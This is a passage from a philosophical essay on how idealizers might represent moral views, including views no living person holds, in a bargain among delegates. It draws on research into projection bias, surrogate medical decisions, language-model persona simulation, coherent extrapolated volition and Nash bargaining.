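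The same choice arises for a moral view. Suppose environmentalists would demand more than twice as much to give up a wetland they already protect as they would pay to protect a similar one. An economist will probably call this a bias and have the environmentalists' delegate value both wetlands equally. A conservationist may think loyalty to particular places is the whole point of the ethic and keep the difference. The environmentalists' own statements may not settle the question, in which case the idealizer decides. She may have to, because a bargaining formula cannot work with a delegate who values the same thing at two different prices. But she should describe her choice as regularisation, since another idealizer could have chosen differently without making a mistake.

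### What people think God thinks

Religious believers often have to ask what a perfectly informed mind would say about a modern political question. In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) tested whether believers' answers depend on their own opinions. They asked Americans, some of them in a nationally representative sample, about issues such as abortion, same-sex marriage, the death penalty and the Iraq war. Participants gave their own opinions, then estimated God's and other people's. In all four surveys, participants' own opinions were closer to those they attributed to God than to those they attributed to anyone else.

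This could just mean that believers get their opinions from their religion, as The NESS, a sceptics' society, observed in *The Ultimate Argument from Authority* (2009). Two experiments tested which way the influence runs by changing people's opinions first. In one, participants read persuasive arguments for or against affirmative action, and those who read the case for it became more likely to say that God supported it too. In the other, participants gave speeches about the death penalty, which tends to shift speakers' opinions towards the position they argue for. Although the arguments gave participants no new information about God, their estimates of God's opinions moved with their own, but their estimates of other people's opinions did not do so consistently.

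A brain-scanning study also supports this conclusion. When people thought about God's beliefs, their brain activity was closer to that for their own beliefs than it was when they thought about another person's. This evidence is weaker, since similar activity does not show how people reach their answers.

The shift in the experiments is not obviously irrational. Someone who believes that God is right about everything, and has just become convinced that affirmative action is right, should conclude that God supports it. The same reasoning applies to any idealized mind. If I think wild animals' suffering matters, I should expect a fully informed environmentalist to agree, since otherwise I would be saying that full information leads people away from the truth. An idealizer can therefore read her own opinions into a view just because she believes they are true, without being careless or dishonest,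 so urging her to be more honest won't help. But supporters and opponents of affirmative action cannot both be right about God's view, so for at least one group, asking what God thinks has not corrected a mistaken opinion.

According to the University of Chicago, the researchers allowed that God's presumed beliefs may still guide people who are uncertain and so have no firm opinion to project. This matters for questions such as digital minds, where an idealizer may have fewer opinions to impose but also more freedom to invent.

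In 2012 Lee Ross, Yphtach Lelkes and Alexandra Russell published a survey that asked liberal and conservative American Christians what Jesus would think about current issues if he were alive today. The views the two groups attributed to him differed almost as much as their own. But conservatives placed Jesus to the left of themselves on taxes to reduce inequality and on the treatment of immigrants, and liberals placed him to the right of themselves on abortion and gay marriage. Apparently the Gospels and church teaching limited what either group could attribute to him.

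Each group then gave more importance to the issues on which Jesus was closer to its own views. Liberals were more likely to treat care for the poor as central to their faith, and conservatives sexual morality. An idealizer could likewise give more weight to the parts of Catholicism closer to their own views without misreporting any doctrine. A delegate who ranks helping migrants above opposing abortion will make different concessions from one with the opposite ranking, even if both accept the same doctrines.

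Neither study tested people idealizing a moral view, and the participants were Americans answering quick questions about politics. No one seems to have run a large independent replication of the experiments that changed people's opinions. *The faces of God in America*, a later study of how American Christians picture God's face, gives indirect support. Liberals and conservatives pictured subtly different faces, and people tended to picture a God similar to themselves in age and attractiveness.

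### Finding the true self

Most idealizers would work on the beliefs of living people, so they would have more evidence than believers who consult God. But observers also see their own values in the people around them. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), the philosopher Joshua Knobe discusses Mark Pierpont, an evangelical who urged others to overcome homosexual desires while feeling them himself. Knobe predicts that people will disagree about which side of the conflict is the real Pierpont, depending on whether they think a gay life is valuable. The writer Noah Millman answered that the real Pierpont is the man in conflict, because the desires and the repression "both come from him".

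Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested Knobe's idea with short stories about strangers who had changed. In their first study, 130 people were more likely to say that a change revealed someone's true self if it was for the better. In the second, 201 people judged changes that liberals or conservatives would tend to favour, and their own politics affected which changes they thought revealed a true self.

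The samples were small, but the results have held up. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans, following a plan that reviewers had approved before any data were collected. About 79 percent of participants who read about a police officer changing for the better attributed the change to the officer's true self, compared with about half of those who read about one changing for the worse. The pattern did not hold for every story. When a boss changed for the worse, 59 percent saw the boss's true self in the change, compared with 44 percent when a boss changed for the better.

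For the political stories, participants rated from 1 to 9 how far the person's true self had always been calling them to change. The changes that conservatives might favour included an atheist becoming religious and an unpatriotic person becoming patriotic. Those that liberals might favour included a sexist becoming egalitarian and someone who denied global warming coming to support the environment. The average ratings were:

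| | Liberal participants | Conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changes liberals might favour | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Changes conservatives might favour | 4.89 | 6.63 |

The effect of politics was much larger than in the original study. American politics may have become more divided since then, but Lee and Feldman also asked after each story whether the change was liberal or conservative, which may have made participants think more about politics. Some of the stories were also poor tests. One of the supposedly liberal changes was a greedy person becoming generous, which conservatives presumably approve of too. This may explain why the two groups differ less in the first row than in the second.

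The participants also knew only how the strangers had changed, so they had little besides their own values to judge by. An idealizer who has spent years among environmentalists would know far more, but her question is close to the one in these experiments. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, connect beliefs about the true self with the way observers' moral judgements affect their opinions about what a person values. An idealizer who asks what environmentalists really value may see the values she admires as deeper than the ones she doesn't.

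### When the person can answer

Nobody can check whether the participants were right about God's views or a stranger's true self. Doctors face a similar question when they need to know what an unconscious patient would want, but researchers can test relatives' guesses by asking patients while they are still well.

In 2001, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues tested whether people project their own wishes onto someone else when predicting that person's medical choices. They studied 60 college students, who each made predictions about a parent, and 361 elderly outpatients with the people they had chosen to decide for them. The surrogates predicted whether the other person would want life-sustaining treatment in various imagined illnesses, and said what they would want themselves. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's, and most of their errors came from projection.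 But predictions that matched the surrogate's own wishes were right more often than predictions that went against them.

Projection can help because people close to each other often want similar things. Suppose 70 percent of a group want a treatment. If each member guesses that another member, picked at random, wants what she wants, 58 percent of the guesses will be right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If people from a different group, in which only 30 percent want the treatment, make the same guess about members of the first group, 42 percent will be right (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3), which is worse than a coin toss. An idealizer's own opinions are therefore some evidence about a view if she belongs to its tradition, but may be misleading if she doesn't.

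In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies, with nearly 20,000 predictions, and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 68 percent of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed those wishes with them. An earlier study by a group that included Fagerlin found that predicting the most common choice among patients worked about as well as asking the chosen surrogate. The illnesses were all imagined, and a daughter at a real bedside might think harder. But the surrogates only had to predict what the patient already wanted. An idealizer has to get that right and then predict how reflection would change it, and nobody can check that second prediction by asking the person.

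### Language models speaking for groups

Language models make similar mistakes when they answer as members of a group. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) tested four models on 16 demographic identities in studies with 3,200 people. The models often sounded more like outsiders describing the group than like its members. The researchers trace this partly to the training data, in which authors seldom state their identity, so much of the text that mentions blindness, for instance, comes from sighted people. The models' answers also varied less than people's did. Changing the prompts and settings reduced both problems but did not remove them.

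Later in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave models extensive survey data about particular Americans and had the models answer for them in 19 new studies. The correlation between the models' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2, and the models' answers again varied less. The models were better at representing people who were educated, well off and politically moderate, so they may represent a contemplative order or a strict sect poorly. Newer models may be more accurate. Anyone who wants to use one as an idealizer could repeat these tests on the view's adherents, but the tests would only show how well the model predicts their present opinions.

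### Comparing idealizers who disagree

This evidence makes it reasonable to assume that an idealizer's opinions will affect her results unless something prevents it, but it doesn't show that faithful idealization is impossible. Surrogates gave the right answer about two thirds of the time, and conservative Christians could describe Jesus as further left than themselves. Few participants in these studies had been trained, paid or even asked to resist projection, and nobody checked their answers before they were used.

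One check is to have several people with opposed opinions idealize the same view. Suppose three such people each work out how much wild land reflective environmentalists would want people to leave alone.

| Idealizer | Own opinion | Result for reflective environmentalists |
|---|---|---|
| Conservationist | 90% | 70% |
| Wildlife vet | 50% | 60% |
| Farmer | 10% | 50% |

For every 40 points of difference between the idealizers' own opinions, their results differ by 10. If nothing else differs between them, about a quarter of each idealizer's opinion has carried over into the result. Even the farmer concludes that environmentalists would want half the land left alone, so the environmentalists' delegate can safely ask for half. Asking for more would require checking the arguments to see whether the conservationist found something the farmer missed.

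Every idealizer has an opinion, so the organisers can't correct the results by calculating what an idealizer without one would say. They could use an idealizer who shares the adherents' present opinion as the baseline. If environmentalists now want to leave 80 percent of the land alone, the pattern in the table gives 67.5 percent for such an idealizer. But this replaces an outsider's projection with the adherents' own. It assumes that their present opinion is the right starting point, and so favours the view as held.

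The ratings from Lee and Feldman's participants illustrate such a comparison. Liberals and conservatives both rated the changes that liberals might favour above 5, the midpoint of the scale. For the changes that conservatives might favour, one group's rating was above the midpoint and the other's was below it. If these groups had been idealizing someone, the organisers could have relied on the first result but not the second.

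Opponents can agree and still be mistaken. All three idealizers live in the same century, have probably read some of the same books, and may share assumptions that a monk or a medieval peasant would notice. They could also agree on every item but rank the items differently, as the liberal and conservative Christians did, so the comparison has to cover priorities as well as opinions.

A third problem arises if the opponents are rivals in the bargain. A developer who wants the environmentalists to ask for little has a reason to report that, after reflection, they would be happy with a few parks. The organisers could reduce this temptation by choosing idealizers who disagree with the environmentalists but have nothing to gain from the deal. Even then, one idealizer may be right and the others wrong. If the organisers act only on what all of them accept, a single idealizer can block any improvement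 she dislikes.

### Passing for an adherent

Another check is whether the idealizer understands the view at all. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which someone tries to explain an opposing ideology so well that its supporters can't tell the explanation from one of their own. To test an idealizer of Catholicism, the organisers could ask her and a practising Catholic to write answers to the same questions, then have 100 other Catholics guess which author is the Catholic. If the judges are only guessing, about 50 will be right, though chance could easily make it anywhere from 40 to 60. An idealizer whom 58 judges identified might therefore still have passed, but one whom 80 identified would have failed.

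In 2012 Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt reported a study of a similar task, in which 2,212 Americans completed a questionnaire about moral concerns, either for themselves or as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. People on both sides knew which concerns mattered more to which group, but they exaggerated the difference, and liberals were the least accurate. People overstated how extreme their own side was as well as the other. This tendency to exaggerate one's own side is a serious weakness in the test, because if Catholics stereotype other Catholics, an outsider who writes a stereotype could seem more authentic than a real member with unusual opinions.

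The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans ran a similar game in which judges remotely questioned two people, one of whom was pretending to belong to the other's group. Colour-blind people could usually pass for people with normal colour vision, because they had spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People with normal vision found it much harder to pass for colour-blind. This suggests that an idealizer's long immersion among the adherents matters more than sharing their experience. A lapsed monk or a monastery's lay cook might do better than a scholar who has read all of the order's books.

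The test is best suited to a view as its adherents hold it. If an idealizer writes that some forests need fire, environmentalists who think fire only does harm will recognize her as an outsider, and she will fail because she corrected their mistake. It makes more sense to test her on the present view first, and let her suggest improvements only if she passes. Passing would show that she can describe the view without distorting it, and perhaps that she can tell which beliefs its members care about most. But someone who can imitate a view perfectly can still steer her improvements toward her own opinions.

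### Asking the adherents

Living adherents could check a human idealizer's version of their view just as they could check a simulation's. This check answers Berlin's objection most directly, since an idealizer whose account they approve is no longer attributing to them a view they haven't accepted.

Sincere approval can still reflect the method that produced it, as a story about the statistician Leonard Savage illustrates. When someone first showed him two choices between gambles, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Many people make the same pair of choices, which violates Savage's own theory of rational choice.

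He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide all the gambles. In each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so he ignored them and asked what he wanted from the other 11. He preferred $500,000 for certain to 10 chances in 11 of $2,500,000, so he reversed his second choice and felt he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this line of reflection led to the one correct answer. Savage trusted his feelings about the 11 tickets more than his feelings about the original gambles, so he reversed one of his choices. If he had trusted his feelings about the gambles more, he might have reversed the other choice instead, or decided that the theory was wrong. His approval shows little more than that he could live with the result.

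An interviewer can have the same effect on other people. Some researchers suggest that when a patient gives inconsistent answers about medical treatment, a doctor should point this out and ask the patient to reconsider. A patient who then changes an answer may have found out what she wants, or may have deferred to a doctor whose theory requires consistency. An idealizer who leads environmentalists step by step to her conclusion could likewise win their approval through deference, without intending to. The organisers could guard against this by having a second idealizer with opposite opinions lead another group of environmentalists through the same questions. If each group approves its own idealizer's version, the approval is evidence of the idealizers' skill rather than of what environmentalists think.

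Adherents may also reject a real improvement. Suppose an idealizer proposes 100 changes to the environmental ethic, of which 50 are real improvements and 50 are her own opinions presented as improvements. The adherents approve 60 percent of the real improvements and 20 percent of the others. The organisers also require an opposed idealizer to agree, and she accepts 80 percent of the real improvements and 30 percent of the others, independently of the adherents' decisions.

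| | Improvements kept | Disguised opinions kept | Share that are improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Adherents approve | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Adherents and opposed idealizer approve | 24 | 3 | 89% |

The invented figures show why a stricter procedure is not always better. With both checks, almost every remaining change is a real improvement, but the environmentalists lose 26 of the 50 improvements they could have had. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes do. The organisers can be strict if rejecting a change only leaves some trees on a plain, but they should be more reluctant if the change would have stopped the delegate from trading away something irreplaceable.

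When the organisers reject a change that concerns a fact, they can often tell which kind of change it was, because an ecologist can settle whether the plain was ever a forest. But an ecologist can't settle whether reflective environmentalists would put the suffering of wild animals above the wildness of the land. If an idealizer claims that they would and the view's adherents disagree, she may conclude that they haven't thought about it long enough, and they may conclude that she cares more about animals than about their ethic.

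## Should a view that no living person holds have a seat?

Giving a seat to a view that no living person holds takes influence away from views that living people hold, so it needs a justification. That justification depends partly on why nobody holds the view. Some views, such as certain religions, lost their last believers centuries ago. Others have no believers yet, and some of those have never occurred to anyone. If an idealizer misreads an unheld view, no adherent can correct her, as environmentalists could if she misread theirs.

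### Four kinds of unheld view

Some moral views no longer have any adherents. Manichaeism, a religion that spread from Persia to the Roman Empire and China, taught that matter traps particles of divine light, many of them in plants, so its strictest members would not pick fruit. The last communities seem to have disappeared from China several hundred years ago, but a delegate for Manichaeism could still ask the other parties to leave the plants on some planet uncut.

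Living people would reach some other views if they reflected. In the example of 100 people who disagree about wild land, ten would move to view C, which none of them holds today. C might be the view that people should let wild animals die out gently and keep only the plants.

Future people may hold views suited to places where nobody has lived, such as an ethic that settlers on a distant moon might have about its ice and craters. Finally, there are theories that nobody has thought of. Nobody can name a current example, but total utilitarianism was presumably such a theory in ancient Egypt.

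These kinds can overlap, since the ten people might, on reflection, arrive at a theory that is new to everyone. The kinds differ in how much a delegate could find out about the view. A Manichaean delegate can study surviving texts, and a delegate for C can study living people. The settlers' delegate can only guess from what life on the moon would be like, and a delegate for an undiscovered theory has no evidence at all.

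### Three grounds for a seat

An unheld view might deserve a seat because a living person has a claim to be heard, because the view might be right, or because people hold it at some other time or place. These grounds lead to different verdicts.

| View | A living person's claim | Chance of being right | Holders elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct | None | Some | Past believers |
| Reached on reflection | Disputed, since the people are alive but don't hold it now | Often higher | None, unless people do the reflecting |
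| Future | None yet | Some | Only if those people come to exist |
| Never thought of | None | Some for all such theories together | Unknown |

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on the claim to be heard, and extrapolates only people who are now alive. According to Arbital, this is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. The dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, cannot complain about being excluded. If most living people, once extrapolated, would think it fair to include him, the AI will do so. It will include other mammals and intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe on the same condition. Including them from the start could make a mistake permanent, whereas living people's extrapolated wishes can still protect them if they are left out.

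Under this arrangement, vegans would have to use some of their own influence to protect animals, which Arbital's entry defends as fair to people who care about other things. A historian who admired the Manichaeans could likewise use part of her share on their behalf, but if no living person would do so even after reflection, the Manichaeans would get nothing.

CEV includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who can't support or oppose the project, partly because they will live in the future it shapes. That reason applies equally to people not yet born. A reader commenting on the entry lists other possible rules, such as equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or weight for the people who would have existed in future generations, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice.

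Kira doesn't need claimants, because she can give a seat to any view that might be true, and a view's lack of adherents is only weak evidence against it. The persecution of the Manichaeans by governments doesn't show that they were wrong about plants, but botany does, so Kira would probably give their view very little credence. She has more reason to take C seriously, because people would come to it by thinking carefully about a view they already held. The settlers' ethic deserves credence if life on the moon would teach them something about value, but not if the ethic would only help them ration water.

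Kira can also set aside some credence for theories nobody has thought of, since every past list of moral theories has turned out to be incomplete. A delegate for these theories could not make specific demands, but it could ask the others to postpone irreversible decisions, or to leave some galaxies unclaimed in case someone discovers a better use for them.

Counting past and future holders could leave the living with little weight. People do honour some wishes of the dead, such as those in wills, and a Manichaean who asked her descendants to spare an orchard might have a similar claim. But demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, of whom about 8 billion are alive. If each person had equal weight, the living would have less than 7 percent of the total. Future people could outnumber both the living and the dead.

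Which future people will exist also depends on the deal. If the delegates give the moon to settlers, the ethic of ice and craters may develop there, and its holders will be glad of the decision. If they give it to a mining company, nobody will ever hold the ethic or miss it. Either decision would seem right afterwards, so the delegates can't use the prospect of future holders to choose between the two.

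### Holders in distant parts of the universe

Some views that nobody on Earth holds may have adherents on distant planets. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives a self-interested reason to take their values into account. He starts from a game by the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people who think alike each choose, without communicating, whether to give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. Whatever the others do, each player is $5 better off taking the money. But each gets $38 (19 × 2) if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes. Oesterheld thinks a player should give, because the players think alike and so her giving makes it more likely that the others give too.

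A large enough universe probably contains many beings who reason as we do and care about different things. Suppose people here have already removed nearly all the suffering they can, and could do a great deal for art while giving up little. Somewhere else, art lovers may have more art than they need and a lot of suffering they could easily relieve. Neither group can ever affect the other or learn what it did. Oesterheld argues that if we help values like theirs when we would give up little to do so, that is evidence that they help values like ours.

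On this argument, not every view with a distant holder counts. We gain nothing by helping beings who don't reason in this way, or who don't care what happens on our side of the universe. We also have to know what they want and be able to provide it. Oesterheld imagines a civilization of very good mathematicians who value only new and interesting theorems and would probably find any theorem of ours before we did. A theory that nobody here has thought of gets no seat, even if billions of distant beings hold it, because we don't know what they want.

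The argument also covers only the part of each view that concerns faraway things. Oesterheld counts only these values because we and distant beings can affect each other only through what we each do where we are. People's values about faraway things can differ from what they want close to home, as with a father who favours legal cannabis but would hate his daughter to smoke it. If beings like the moon settlers exist in another galaxy, we would have a reason to respect our own ice and craters for their sake, but no reason to consider how they want to run their own moon.

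Oesterheld argues against giving extra weight to one's own values. Suppose two cooperators in similar positions must each sometimes choose between a benefit for their own values and a slightly larger one for the other's. If both favour their own values even a little, both will pass up some of the larger benefits and end up worse off. He is moderately confident of this but has no formal proof. He also thinks a value system's gains should probably be proportional to the resources its holders contribute. A view that many distant beings hold would then get more than a rare one, and a possible view that nobody holds would get nothing.

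He also asks whether to idealize these values. He sees little difficulty in correcting factual mistakes, but more in using moral arguments, because some are closer to tricks. In theory, we should idealize others' values in whatever way they would want us to, though he thinks it is very hard in practice to find out what way that is.

He warns against idealizing other people's values towards one's own opinions. He is tempted to think that deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, would favour intervening in nature, or even destroying habitats, if they understood how much wild animals suffer. But they might similarly think that he would love wild nature if he spent more time looking at it, and he would not want them to treat his values that way. In his framework, if we idealize other beings' values towards our own, we should expect beings who think like us to do the same to ours. This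 gives a delegate a reason for restraint even if no adherent can complain.

The argument assumes that the universe is very large, that distant beings reason similarly enough to us, and that we should choose an action partly for what it indicates about others' choices. Many decision theorists reject the last assumption and hold that only an action's effects matter. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this work, researchers now call the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds", and it is no longer one of the organisation's research priorities.

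### Seating discourses instead of people

*Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer 2008) proposes that assemblies should sometimes represent discourses, which could give a seat to a view with few adherents or none. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, including which things exist, who can act, what motivates them and which metaphors fit. The paper's opening example is the singer Bono, who says that he represents many people in Africa who never asked him to. Dryzek and Niemeyer think his claim makes more sense if he represents a particular discourse about Africa, one that portrays Africans as victims of an unjust world and that few Africans may share.

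One of Dryzek and Niemeyer's reasons is that people are divided within themselves. A government employee may prefer one party's principles but vote for another because she fears for her job. Her vote expresses only the fear, while an assembly of discourses would represent her principles too. Another reason is that decisions improve when critics attack a proposal from every direction. Dryzek and Niemeyer therefore want every relevant discourse represented, regardless of how many people share it, and suggest that a debate may even benefit from "a vantage point to which nobody subscribes".

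To find the discourses, they suggest Q methodology. Researchers collect several hundred statements about an issue from interviews, letters to newspapers and radio programmes, and choose 35 to 60 of them. Each participant sorts the statements from most agree to most disagree. A statistical procedure then finds a small number of typical ways of sorting, which the researchers interpret as discourses. It also calculates how closely each participant matches each discourse. The people who match a discourse best can represent it.

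A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses: continued commitment to democracy despite its failures, regret over the end of the Soviet Union, and hope for economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The person who best matched the democratic discourse, a public relations manager, scored 70 out of 100. A student and a construction worker who said he didn't care about politics tied for the best match to the autocratic discourse, with 60.

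The method sometimes detects a discourse that many people find slightly appealing but nobody fully holds. Suppose researchers ask 300 people to sort statements about space settlement, and find a discourse that says lifeless places deserve respect. The woman who matches it best scores only 30 on it, and she scores 55 on ordinary environmentalism. Dryzek and Niemeyer would consider making her the representative of the first discourse anyway, because it might be an early form of a view that will matter later. It might also be the last trace of a view that is dying out.

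Q methodology can find only views that appear in living people's answers. To find extinct views, researchers would have to use historical sources, which Dryzek and Niemeyer also allow. Neither method can find a theory that nobody has thought of, and a study of people on Earth would reveal little about what settlers will think after three centuries on a moon.

Dryzek and Niemeyer's case for equal treatment also concerns argument, not the division of resources. Hearing one more critic adds an hour to a debate, but giving the critic an equal share in a bargain could leave the other parties with a million fewer galaxies. Dryzek and Niemeyer don't claim that discourses should have such power. They would give discourses no veto, and they think an assembly of discourses might only advise a legislature. A view that no one holds could similarly be represented in the debate before a bargain but have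 no weight in the bargain itself.

### Who can hold the delegate to account?

Nobody can vote out a delegate who betrays the discourse they represent. The researchers who choose the delegates might also become a new elite that answers to no one. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that elections can't keep such a delegate honest, and suggest other controls. Researchers can limit themselves to statements that people actually make, describe each discourse in plain language, and ask the people who match it whether the description fits them. Those people can then choose the delegate. Afterwards, the delegate has to keep speaking in terms that make sense within the discourse and justify any change of mind in those terms. An environmentalist who switches from talking about nature's own value to talking about its economic benefits would fail this test.

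These controls work for a discourse that some living people share. Historians would have to check a Manichaean delegate in place of adherents. They could tell whether her arguments fit the surviving texts, but probably not whether she was right to give up a thousand orchards for one temple, because the texts were not written to settle such trades. The settlers could judge their delegate only after the deal had decided what became of their moon. A delegate for a theory that nobody has thought of would have no terms in which to justify anything. When people can check less, a delegate has to fill in more, and the evidence on projection suggests that she will do so with her own opinions.

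### Assigned dissenters and real ones

If the seat is meant to improve the debate, it may not matter much whether the delegate represents the view faithfully, as long as she makes the others think. In 1587 the Catholic Church introduced an official with this job, the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. Psychologists have tested whether a devil's advocate has the same effect as someone who really disagrees.

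In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment in which groups of four decided by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Each participant first favoured less than $150,000, and saw scripted messages that seemed to come from the other three. In some groups, one of these supposed members argued for a much higher sum. Participants either took this to be the person's real opinion or learned that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. People who thought the dissent was sincere considered both sides of the case, whereas people who faced a devil's advocate mostly produced more reasons for the opinion they already had.

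In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem and then listed as many solutions as they could. The experiment compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, whose own opinion was unknown to the group, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Only the real dissenter led people to find more and better solutions. Most surprisingly, the benefit disappeared even when the group knew that the advocate believed what she argued, so that she differed from the real dissenter only in having been asked to play the part.

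Real disagreement also worked better than a devil's advocate in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed were less likely to look only for information that supported their favourite option. But a devil's advocate may still be better than no dissent at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment in which team members each held different relevant information, teams with a devil's advocate made better choices than teams that simply talked, though they also had more personal friction.

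A delegate for a view without adherents is always playing a part, so the other delegates may find it easy to dismiss her arguments. Choosing a delegate who has come to believe in the view might not help, given what happened to the sincere devil's advocate. Letting a believer join the debate without an assignment would probably work better. After the Church ended the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. The Church rejected his argument, but his opposition was clearly sincere.

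These experiments weaken the case for seating unheld views to improve the debate, but they have less bearing on seats that carry bargaining power. Nemeth suggests that people treat a devil's advocate differently partly because they can't persuade someone who is playing a part. In a bargain, delegates don't have to persuade one another. If the Manichaean delegate controls 2 percent of the resources, the others have to offer her something for her cooperation, even if they doubt her sincerity.

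### How many seats?

Anyone can invent a new moral view by varying an existing one, so the number of possible views is endless. Suppose utilitarianism, environmentalism and a religion each have one equal seat. If utilitarianism is then divided into ten versions that disagree about what wellbeing is, and each version gets an equal seat, the utilitarians have ten seats out of twelve, although nobody has changed their mind. Seating views that nobody holds makes this kind of splitting much easier to exploit, because nobody has to find a believer for each new version. An admirer of the moon ethic could list 988 versions that differ only in how much ice people may melt, and these would take 988 of the resulting 1,000 seats.

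Suppose instead that the organisers first fix a credence for each of the three families of views, say a third each, and later reserve 4 percent for all unheld views together.

| Views on the list | Utilitarian share, equal seats | Utilitarian share, fixed credence | Moon ethic's share, equal seats | Moon ethic's share, fixed credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three original views | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
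| Utilitarianism in ten versions | 83% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 988 moon ethics | 1% | 32% | 98.8% | 4% |

With fixed credence, splitting a view divides its weight without adding to it. Each utilitarian version ends with 3.2 percent, and the ten still add up to 32 percent. Newberry and Ord find a similar flaw in the rule that a person should follow whichever theory she thinks most likely. Suppose she is 90 percent sure of utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and gives the other 10 percent to egoism. Each utilitarian version then has 9 percent, so she must follow egoism under this rule, though she is 90 percent sure that it is false.

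The organisers have to fix the total before anyone lists the versions. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people tend to give a category a higher probability when someone spells out what it contains, so a long list of moon ethics could raise the total even if nobody intended it to.

Credence also belongs to an individual, so a group of people bargaining together has no single credence in a view. Each person could instead assign part of their own share to unheld views. If 100 people have one share each and give up 4 percent on average, the unheld views get four shares. Contributors could also choose the delegate and take their contributions back if she ignored the view she was supposed to represent, which would help with accountability. But the delegate would then answer to people who sympathise with the view without holding it, and views that attract no sympathy would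 get nothing, as in CEV.

### Views that want others harmed

Some views that could claim a seat are hostile to everyone else. Cederborg's argument, which Yudkowsky reports on Arbital, shows that giving such a view even a tiny weight can be dangerous when a lottery decides what happens if no deal is reached. In the example, 1 percent of people want to make a hell for others, and they can demand everything because hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good.

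Even a milder hell would give the minority a lot of bargaining power. Suppose that for the other 99 percent, heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0, and hell is worth −50. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 to them on average, so the minority could still demand about half of everything. The minority has to want the hell for its own sake, because a threat it would not carry out would not make the lottery worse.

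The same problem affects Newberry and Ord's parliament. The option with the most votes wins, which protects Kira from the hell. But the other delegates still make the concessions, because they believe a lottery will decide.

If seats belong to living people, the organisers can at least hope that few people want others to suffer. If seats can go to any possible view, they can't rely on that, because every view has an opposite. Someone could describe an ethic on which forests should burn because environmentalists love them. Low credence in a hostile view helps less than it seems to. Even with a weight of 0.01 percent, the view could take everything if it threatened a harm about 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, and some people do think extreme suffering is that much worse than happiness is good.

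None of the three grounds supports a seat for a hostile view that nobody holds. No living person is asking to be heard, and Kira can reasonably be almost certain that other people's agony is not good in itself. Distant holders would not help its case, because cooperation between value systems is worthwhile only if both can gain. Oesterheld gives the example of a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel. Neither can help the other without an equal loss, so they have nothing to trade. A view that values other people's losses leaves even less room for a deal.

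A living person who wants others to suffer is harder to exclude, because he has the same claim to be heard as anyone else, and he may also want ordinary things, such as a house and a garden, that the others could give him with little sacrifice. If the bargain did not start from a lottery, he could threaten only the harm he could do by himself.

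## How does the choice change the terms of the bargain?

What each party could do on its own determines what happens if the talks fail. A bargaining formula starts from that outcome and from how much each party values each possible deal. Idealizing a party's moral view can change how much the party values the deals and how bad it finds failure, so its share may change substantially even if its bargaining weight stays the same.

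### Multiplying the gains

The best-known formula is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the deal for which this product is largest:

(A's value for the deal − A's value for failure) × (B's value for the deal − B's value for failure)

Economists call the outcome of failed talks the disagreement point, and each bracket is one party's gain over it. A deal that gives A everything and leaves B no better off than if talks had failed scores zero, so deals from which both gain score higher. If the seats have different weights, the organisers raise each bracket to the power of that party's weight.

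Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out four conditions and notes Nash's proof that only Nash's formula meets them all. No other available deal is better for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions gain equally. The units in which a party expresses its values don't affect the deal. If some of the deals the parties didn't choose are removed, their choice stays the same.

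The condition about units limits how an idealizer can change a view's share. Suppose she reports that environmentalists, after reflection, would care ten times as intensely about wild planets. Every number in their bracket becomes ten times larger, and the bargain still results in the same deal. Their share changes only if the shape of their scale changes, for example if a second galaxy becomes as valuable to them as the first.

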